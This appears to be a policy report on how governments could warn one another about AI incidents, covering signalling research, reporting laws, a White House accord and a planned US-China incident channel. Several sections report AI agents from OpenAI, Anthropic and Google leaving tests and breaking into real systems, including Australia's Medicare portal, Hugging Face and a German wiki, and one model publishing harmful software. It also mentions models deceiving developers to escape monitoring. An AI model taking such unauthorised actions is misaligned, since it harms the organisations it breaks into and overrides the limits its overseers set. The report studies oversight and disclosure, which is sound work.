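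Gorbachev gave Reagan's government much more reassuring evidence. He signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles in 1987 and began withdrawing from Afghanistan in 1988. Reagan met him repeatedly and came to trust him, but Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, did not. Personal impressions can also mislead. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". By then Germany's rapid rearmament had shifted the military balance in its favour, which should have alarmed Chamberlain if leaders judged intentions mainly by military strength.

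*In the Eye of the Beholder* reports strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations. The evidence from intelligence services is less decisive than that from leaders. Under Carter, the services' reports fit both selective attention and the explanation based on military strength, because analysts who count weapons out of habit write much the same reports as analysts who think weapons reveal intentions. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, since dictatorships have not opened enough of their archives. The cases therefore don't show how Chinese leaders judge an American message, and the US-Chinese channel depends on their judgment as much as on that of American leaders.

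If leaders do attend mainly to vivid information, the evidence recommended on the basis of the models has a serious weakness. A list of network addresses is dull, while B's minister has seen pictures of ambulances turning away from the hospital. Her technicians may find the logs convincing but fail to persuade her. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo notes that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. A could make the evidence more vivid by having its chief engineer explain the logs to her on a video call. But this would also give a skilled liar a better chance of deceiving her, and Chamberlain's letter shows that leaders can be too confident in their ability to spot one.

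### The Berlin crisis in 18,000 documents

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western allies six months to withdraw from West Berlin. He issued a second ultimatum in June 1961, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) uses documents from this crisis to measure which Soviet words and actions worried the White House most.

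The researchers collected 3,977 sets of State Department cables and similar records of private Soviet statements, 10,715 translated public statements, and 3,726 internal White House documents. They split the texts into 300-word passages, read about 500 to 800 from each collection, and marked those that expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements and applied it to the remaining passages. For actions, they found 91 hostile acts in newspaper coverage, including the building of the Berlin Wall.

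On average, the White House produced about two and a half documents a week that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. In the analyses that counted only statements by senior Soviet officials, one more hostile act raised this number by 12–15% over the long run. A private threat raised it by 5–8% and a public one by 2–3%, so it took about five to seven private threats from Moscow to produce one more such document.

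Katagiri and Min conclude that governments give more weight to each other's private statements than to public ones. The usual argument is that public statements matter more because they make it harder for a leader to back down. They argue that a public statement has to serve several audiences, so the receiver can't be sure that it is meant for him. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States publicly raised its nuclear alert level to show Moscow its resolve, but many Soviet leaders concluded that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

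The gap between private and public threats is less certain than the percentages suggest. The estimate for senior officials' public threats is so imprecise that these threats could have as large an effect as private ones. The outcome measure may also favour private messages, because a letter to the president needs a reply, and officials write memoranda about it whether or not anyone believes it.

The finding about actions is firmer, but their cost may not explain it. In 81 of the 91 hostile acts, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys. Holding up a truck costs very little, though it carries some risk of a fight. The White House may have reacted to these acts because they were hard to miss. Attention was certainly scarce, as the National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of the 172 meetings it held between 1958 and November 1963.

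The Berlin study supports using a private line for warnings, since a private message at least has one clear addressee, but it is less encouraging about how much the message can achieve. By the time A's warning arrives, B has already lost its hospital to a hostile act, and a few sentences from a rival may count for much less than that. The study also measured only whether Soviet threats made Washington more worried, so it does not show that private statements would work equally well for reassurance.

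### Rosato's case against confidence

Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that a great power can rarely be confident that another means it no harm. Leaders can hide their plans, and the signs that observers use instead, such as a state's ideology or arms policy, usually fit both peaceful and hostile intentions. Even a correct judgement may soon be out of date, because intentions change and new leaders come to power.

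Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *International Security*, where his article had appeared, and defended costly signals and ideology as sources of useful information about a rival. Rosato's argument fits Weinberger's continued distrust of Moscow better than it fits the several American leaders who changed their minds because of Gorbachev's record.

Even if Rosato is right, B can still have good reason to believe a warning. B's minister doesn't have to be confident, because even a 67% chance of an accident can justify holding back. She also has a narrower question to answer than Rosato's great powers do, which is whether somebody in A ordered one particular operation. Evidence of what happened may survive in logs and on servers, whereas no such evidence exists yet of what A's leaders will want in ten years.

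A hostile government can have an accident and tell the truth about it while planning harm elsewhere, and Israel's apology for attacking the USS Liberty met with disbelief even though Israel was friendly. Officials may still judge an incident by their view of the rival's general character. Experiments have examined this tendency most closely.

### Experiments with threats

Quek's experiments test four ways a signal can be costly. Two are Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Quek added instalment costs, which a sender commits to paying in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and reducible costs, which a sender pays at once but can partly recover by doing what it said it would do. For example, a government that buys bandages before a war has already paid for something it would need in order to fight, so fighting becomes cheaper and its threat to fight more believable.

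In December 2017, Quek gave 1,707 American adults a short story in which country X threatened to go to war unless country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. There were 12 groups of about 140 people each. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

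Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was high. Reducible costs made it more believable at both low and high cost. People seem to ignore small sacrifices unless they can see how the sacrifice makes the threatened action easier.

The design removes almost everything that complicates a real crisis. The countries had no names or history, and participants judged the dispute from outside and were given the cost as a number instead of having to estimate it. In the same article, Quek describes an earlier experiment in which people played a game with one another. Players given more reason to fight were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they saw the signal.

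Reducible costs could be useful for a warning, although Quek tested them only with threats. A might deposit money with a neutral country and promise to open the company's records to inspectors within 30 days. A would get the money back if it opened the records, and B's hospital would keep it if A refused. An innocent A would expect to lose nothing, but a guilty one would have to give up either the money or its secret. The deposit would have to be large, because a state willing to attack a hospital might accept losing a small one to keep its secret.

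Ordinary Americans may react differently from people who govern. To address this, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018). The politicians saw an adversary as more resolved when it made public threats or mobilised its military, and Quek notes that their responses were similar to the wider public's. But they disagreed about how credible these signals were, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained the disagreement better than their military or political experience did.

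Studies of politicians are valuable but small. If researchers gave a warning to 45 politicians and no warning to another 45, they could reliably detect its effect on support for retaliation only if that effect was about 30 percentage points or more. A smaller effect could still change the result of a close cabinet vote.

### Reassurance and prior beliefs

Far fewer experiments deal with reassurance, which is what A needs. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The experiments tested whether concessions that required sacrifices from Iran would bring sceptics and optimists closer together. The concessions drove them further apart, because the people who had needed reassurance least updated their beliefs most.

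In the Bayes example, A's message was assumed to double the odds of an accident for every minister, however suspicious. Suppose one minister starts out thinking an accident is 60% likely, and a more suspicious minister thinks it is 20% likely. If the message doubles the odds for both, they end at 75% and 33%. If the suspicious minister dismisses most of the message, so that her odds rise by only a fifth, she ends at 23%. The gap has grown from 40 points to 52, although both ministers read the same message.

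This doesn't prove that the suspicious minister is irrational. She may think A lies more often, in which case she should give its claims less weight. Yarhi-Milo's sharper test of bias is whether people with identical starting beliefs and equal uncertainty react differently to the same costly signal. Whether or not the minister is biased, A's message may persuade B's optimists but have no effect on the people who most want to retaliate.

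Bad news also affects judgments more than good news. In an experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans read about another state's troop movements. Mobilising a small part of an army was enough to convince them that the state was hostile, but withdrawing even a large part failed to convince them that it was conciliatory. This may explain why Katagiri and Min found that actions had a strong effect while Yarhi-Milo found leaders who ignored costly actions, since the actions in the Berlin study were all hostile and several of those that Weinberger discounted were concessions.

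Most of these experiments survey people individually, but governments decide in meetings. Kertzer and co-authors therefore ran a large experiment in which some people judged an adversary's resolve in small groups. The groups started with higher estimates of its resolve than individuals did and changed them less when they received new information. If the same holds for judgements about guilt, A should try to get its warning to B before B's security council first meets, because the members may settle on an explanation at that meeting that a later message can't easily change.

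Archival and experimental evidence both indicate that people's earlier views strongly affect how they read new evidence. The two methods have different faults, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. The evidence on costs is less consistent. Quek found that high costs made threats more believable, but high costs didn't persuade the sceptics in the Iran experiments. Signals of resolve may work differently from signals of reassurance. Someone who fears a rival will readily believe that its threat is serious, because the threat confirms the fear, but will doubt that a concession is sincere, because it conflicts with the fear.

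### Claims of a machine accident

No published experiment or crisis simulation appears to have tested whether a government's warning that an AI system acted by accident lowers support for retaliation. The closest evidence is the tournament of language models in *AI Arms and Influence*, but the models never disclosed their accidents, so the tournament could not show the effect of a warning.

People might forgive an accident more easily if no human triggered it. But they might also see "the machine did it" as a convenient excuse, or blame A for allowing such a machine to run at all. In that last case they would believe the warning and still want to retaliate, so researchers would have to ask about belief and retaliation separately.

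An experiment on the hospital case would not be difficult to run. All participants would read about the outage and the trace to servers in A. One group would get no message from A, a second would get only A's claim that the outage was an accident, and a third would get that claim with logs that B's technicians had confirmed. A fourth would also get a claim and confirmed logs, but these would attribute the accident to a human employee's mistake, to test whether a machine's involvement affects support for retaliation. Reliably detecting a fall in that support from 50% to 40% would require about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in all, which is fewer than Quek recruited.

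Researchers could then repeat the experiment in China with the roles of the two countries reversed, because nearly all the work described here is about how Americans, and in a few studies Britons and Israelis, see their rivals. A survey couldn't reproduce the pressure on a minister in the first hours of a crisis, but it could show whether checkable evidence persuades suspicious people more than a bare claim does.

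### Observable signs of intent in AI

B's starting belief will also depend on what it thinks A wants from AI in general. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. A government can tie its hands with a public pledge about military AI, or sink costs by building large facilities for testing AI systems. It can commit to instalment costs by agreeing to keep accounting for the chips in its data centres. Funding research on models whose workings people can understand would be a reducible cost, because the government recovers some of the money if those models prove more useful.

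Imbrie and colleagues also compared OpenAI, which published a long account of GPT-4's risks when it released the model, with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude. They considered Anthropic's delay a costly signal of restraint because the company gave up an early lead, and they thought the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT had obscured OpenAI's message about safety. A foreign government watching these companies would also have to guess whether their behaviour reflected government policy, commercial plans or the views of a few executives.

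American public signals about AI are noisy in the way Katagiri and Min describe. The president, Congress, the Pentagon and competing AI companies all make public statements, each for a different audience. On almost any day, analysts in Beijing can find a quotation to support what they already expect, whether they think the United States seeks domination or safety. Fewer people and institutions speak publicly for China's government, but this gives American analysts less to compare its official line with.

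If Yarhi-Milo is right, intelligence services will deal with this uncertainty by counting what they can. For AI, they can count chips, data centres and electricity use, which leave traces in trade records and satellite images. These show capability but reveal less about intentions than missiles do, because a missile has few peaceful uses, while the same data centre can train a model to design medicines one month and a model to break into networks the next. Leaders may instead rely on their impressions of each other. Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, and their opinions of each other could affect how they receive a warning more than an estimate of computing power would.

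Some proposals would make governments act on such uncertain signs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. A state would have to infer the project's purpose from outside before sabotaging it. A government watching for such a bid would also be more likely to see escaped agents as part of one.

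Procurement records may be better evidence of intentions, because an army publishes them to find suppliers and has to describe what it wants to buy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) draws on more than 2,800 Chinese military contract notices related to AI. The notices show which units buy AI and from whom, though they would not include secret contracts. They are close to what Jervis meant by an index, but a government can manipulate an index once it knows that others are watching it. In 2023 Chinese data providers cut off foreign users from some company and academic databases, and the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American research institutes, including CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions. The records that remain open may therefore be the ones Beijing doesn't mind foreigners reading.

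## How the AI incidents of 2026 reached governments

The models and experiments described so far begin after a warning has reached B. In 2026, AI agents made by American companies entered other organisations' systems without permission several times, and the dates of those incidents give some idea of how long a warning might take to arrive. The best documented incident is a break-in at an Australian government website, because the government released the correspondence about it at a senator's request.

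### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The company gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, reports that one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, an agent running the model got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Australian security agencies did not detect the intrusion, and KSL's *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach* reports that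 an official inquiry would examine why.

OpenAI didn't notice at the time either. After the Hugging Face incident in July it began reviewing its earlier tests, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to trace what happened to the email next. Staff saw it the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, rated the incident's impact as "low", informed Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*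 (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the usual figure for the delay. The 84 days run from 18 June, the date of the break-in in US time, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australian time. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was slightly less than 83 days.

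News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. For the next 29, it knew but had not formally told Australia, although the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Australian officials took the last nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. A government channel that worked perfectly, with a duty officer at each end, could have saved those nine days, about a tenth of the total. A law requiring OpenAI to report to Washington as soon as it knew could have saved up to 29 more, but neither measure would have shortened the time before OpenAI knew.

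The United States and Australia are treaty allies and share intelligence closely, so opposed national aims can't explain this delay. OpenAI was slow to find the break-in and slow to report it, and it wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes. According to Albanese, Altman accepted that the company's protocols were "not up to scratch". The news was also bound to embarrass OpenAI, and the alliance between the two governments didn't remove the company's own interests. The Australian side wasn't eager for publicity either. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The same things could have happened if the portal had been Chinese, and the American and Chinese governments would also have had to deal with their distrust of each other.

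The first notice also contained an error. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister eight days later. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia*, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this only after sending the email, so the error doesn't show that it lied. A rival government might still decide that the sender had played down the damage until somebody checked.

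### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, which Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public that week. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, responded by calling for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and for international cooperation (The National, 2026).

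The four days between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's discovery would be dangerous between rival states. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July whether the attackers were American, US officials could truthfully have said only that they didn't know. An official who denied it in good faith would have had to withdraw the denial on 20 July. "We do not know yet" is a much safer first answer, because the channel's value depends on a record of true statements.

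Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that harmful software published by one model ran on 15 systems. A government that wanted to warn others would first have had to find out which countries those systems were in.

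Google's case has the least detail of the four. In September, the company confirmed an incident that occurred during a test of its Gemini model in May, three to five months earlier. Those dates do not show when Google's staff noticed the incident or whom they told.

The table sets the four side by side. "Unclear" marks a step that the accounts named above leave undated.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Google's Gemini test |
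|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 11–13 July | From April | May |
| Detection | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 16 July, by the victim | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attribution | By 12 August | 20 July | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notice to the victim | 10 September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notice to a government | 10 September, the victim being a government agency | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
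| Publication | 23 September | 16 July by Hugging Face, then OpenAI the following week | 30 July | September |

Google and Anthropic may have told officials privately long before they published, so the publication dates show only the latest that governments could have learned of the incidents. In the case of the Medicare break-in, no government could have warned Australia before 12 August unless it had been watching OpenAI's tests itself, and the agent had finished long before then. A warning in August could still have let the agency close the security hole a month sooner. It could also have spared Australian investigators from guessing at a motive if they had found the traffic on their own.

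The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, alongside Anthropic and Meta as firms that reported incidents months after they happened. The Chinese government could therefore have to send warnings as well as receive them.

### What companies count as an incident

Some events never reach governments this way because the company decides they don't need to be reported. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (NDTV, *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*).

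OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety teams put it on one of three tracks. Simple cases must be published within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. They include cases with an outside victim, for which the company promises an initial notice as soon as possible. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been treated as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets fixed deadlines only for the cases that concern foreign governments least. It came out six days after the email to Services Australia and did not appear to mention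 the break-in there.

The choice of trigger would decide how many of these events a US-Chinese channel carried. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare portal break-in would clearly have qualified, and the wiki incident probably would have too. Chan expects a narrower trigger, serious physical or economic harm, which neither incident would have met. Marles called the effects of the Medicare break-in relatively minor. A narrow trigger would spare the duty officers many small cases but leave them with little routine practice.

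### Domestic reporting rules

Four sets of domestic rules cover most of the companies likely to cause an incident that a foreign government would need to hear about.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The definition covers stolen weights, catastrophic harm, and any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, so it would include the hospital outage if a patient was hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and probably met none of these conditions.

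New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, starting when they determine that the incident has happened or have good reason to believe it has.

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Because the duty applies to models on the European market wherever their developer is based, an American company would report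 directly to European officials, and a warning about a hospital in Lyon wouldn't have to go through the American government. It is less clear whether the act covers an experimental model that a company keeps to itself, like the one in the Medicare case.

China has much shorter deadlines. Its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a relatively serious incident to their sector's regulator and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to inform the provincial internet regulator. But these duties fall on the organisation whose network is harmed. If a Beijing company's AI agents disabled a hospital in Ohio while the company's own systems ran normally, the measures would not obviously oblige it to tell anyone.

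| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Passing reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State emergency office | Not provided for |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State financial regulator | Not provided for |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Allowed under confidentiality agreements |
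| China, incident measures | Serious harm to the operator's network or data | 1 or 4 hours for most operators | Regulators and police | Not provided for |

None of the four obliges a government to warn a foreign state. SB 53 lets California officials forward a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security, but does not provide for sending reports abroad. The EU's act comes closest, allowing the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. A 2021 Chinese regulation, by contrast, forbids giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the product. A Chinese company that told a foreign hospital how the company's agents had got in could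 be breaking the law, so the warning would probably have to come from the state.

All of these systems count the reporting deadline from when the company discovers the incident. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. California's 15-day rule would have required a report by 27 August. Either deadline was at least two weeks before the actual email, but even New York's fell 57 days after the break-in. A rule to shorten the time between break-in and discovery would have to address monitoring, for example by requiring companies to check within a day what their agents had connected to. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age, which is too many to check in a few hours.

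Australia is now writing its own rules. The Medicare break-in violated no current law there, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of breaches within a set time, though it hasn't settled how long companies will have. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which gives them less reason to hide a breach, as a no-fault rule would between governments. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, justified the haste by saying that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now need about ten hours with AI. OpenAI's email describing such a weakness went unread for more than three times that ten-hour period.

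### The White House accord

The US government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and both will report to a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

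Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they plan to introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), quotes the statement as promising "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls. Minimum standards for them should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

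If the monitoring works, it could shorten the longest delay in the Medicare case, the weeks before OpenAI knew. It would do little to shorten the 29 days after that. The accord's reports go from the engineers to the auditor to the board, and none of its four layers includes telling a government or a victim. A board committee that learned of escaped agents in a foreign hospital would comply with the accord by making sure the company fixed the fault. OpenAI says publicly that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, so this gap may close for at least one company.

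### A minimal notification for the hospital

Australia's assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said after the Medicare break-in that notices should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, as The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reported. The first two requirements conflict, since a complete account takes days. OpenAI's email is still a reasonable model for the content. It described what the agent had done, said what the company had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing and supporting material. For the hospital, A's duty officer might send something like this:

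> From the duty officer for AI incidents, state A, to the duty officer for AI incidents, state B. First notice, 14:20 UTC. AI agents run by a company in A left a security test at about 06:00 UTC today and entered the network of the hospital named in annex 1. Annex 2 lists the network addresses the agents worked from, the time of each connection and the systems they reached. Annex 3 lists the files they changed and the accounts you should close. At 12:50 UTC the company shut down every agent it could find, but others may still be running. Please tell us of any connection from these addresses after that time. We have found no sign that a government body in A ordered or knew of the intrusion. We have asked three agencies and two have replied. The company has sealed its records of the test, and annex 4 contains their digital fingerprint. We will write again by 18:00 UTC, or sooner if we find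 an error in this notice. An engineer is available now on the number in annex 1.

The fifth item is deliberately weak because A can't yet support a flat denial, even though one would sound better. The Medicare email shows how quickly "no evidence" can go out of date. A says how many agencies it has asked and how many have replied, so B can see that the inquiry is unfinished.

The digital fingerprint in the sixth item is a short code that a computer calculates from a set of files. If anyone alters the files, the code no longer matches. A can send the fingerprint at once without revealing anything in the records. If A opens the records to an inquiry months later, B can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed them since the first afternoon. The fingerprint can't show that the records were accurate when the company sealed them, which matters if the agents had been falsifying logs.

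| Fact | Can B check it? | Why A might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and times | Yes, against the hospital's logs | Little reason |
| Systems reached and files changed | Yes, on the hospital's machines | May support a claim for damages |
| Time of the shutdown | In part, by watching for new traffic | Little reason |
| Name of the company | Perhaps, from the owner of the addresses | Lawsuits or reprisals against the firm |
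| Which model drove the agents | Hardly | Shows a competitor what A's models can do |
| How the agents left the test | No | Exposes a weakness that others could use |
| Who ordered the test, and why | No | May reveal a military or intelligence customer |

The first three rows contain most of what the hospital needs to recover, and A gives up little by sending them. The draft leaves out the last four. Omitting three of those mainly protects the company and its technology, and B could manage without them for a few days. The last row directly concerns whether anyone meant to attack. If A's intelligence service had paid for the test, A would face the same choice Beijing faced over its balloon.

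## The official record of the US-China channel for AI incidents

To warn another country about an AI incident, a duty officer needs to know whom to contact there. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to build a channel for such warnings, and each government published one sentence about it. Officials have since added details in speeches and interviews, but they can revise or disown those remarks more easily than a published text.

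### The talks of 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the White House (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. China sent officials from five ministries and agencies and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Its co-chair was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese statement published by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Geopolitechs itself concluded that the talks produced very limited consensus and no agreement.

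The choice of chairs suggests that the two sides wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. That difference would matter in an emergency, because a diplomat who handles relations with America may first ask what a warning means for the next summit, while B's hospital needs someone to find out what the agents did.

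In June 2024, Chhabra disclosed that China did not accept an American policy restricting the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons (The Washington Times, 2024). Five months later, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, although few reasonable people would argue for the opposite. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Agreeing would also set China apart from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

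The Chinese press release on Sullivan's August 2024 visit to Beijing pointed to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). That round apparently never happened. Before the September 2026 summit, the former American diplomat Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that two years had passed since the governments' last AI safety dialogue. Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration in Washington, and attributes this mainly to staffing. An incident channel that depended on one official's interest could disappear in the same way.

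### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House had issued a fact sheet on the visit two days earlier. A news agency's summary of it, in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers trade boards, Boeing aircraft, beef and North Korea but does not mention AI.

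On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

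Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before Trump met Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. A warning channel is compatible with that wish, because a government can promise to report accidents without limiting what its companies build. During the visit, Xi called for AI that is "always under human control".

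The summit ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, at 11:29 p.m., the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. China published its own list of results the next day.

Negotiators went from a proposal to an announcement in five days, after spending more than a year on one sentence about nuclear weapons. They could move so fast partly because the announcement didn't say how the channel would work.

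### The two texts, line by line

The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted with a slightly altered opening. The Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the seventh of its eight points concerns AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same wording and attributes it to the State Council, China's cabinet.

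| Subject | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such point; "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
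| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Military crisis communication | Absent | A memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Three-way arms control talks with Russia | Trump advocated them | Absent |

The two sentences about the channel are identical except for the technology's name and small differences of grammar, so negotiators had probably agreed on the wording together. In both versions, the governments agreed to establish a channel, so neither claimed that one already existed. The texts are less clear about whether the dialogue had begun. An American official could maintain that it began in September, while a Chinese official could reply that the two sides had only agreed to begin it. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange without identifying the previous one.

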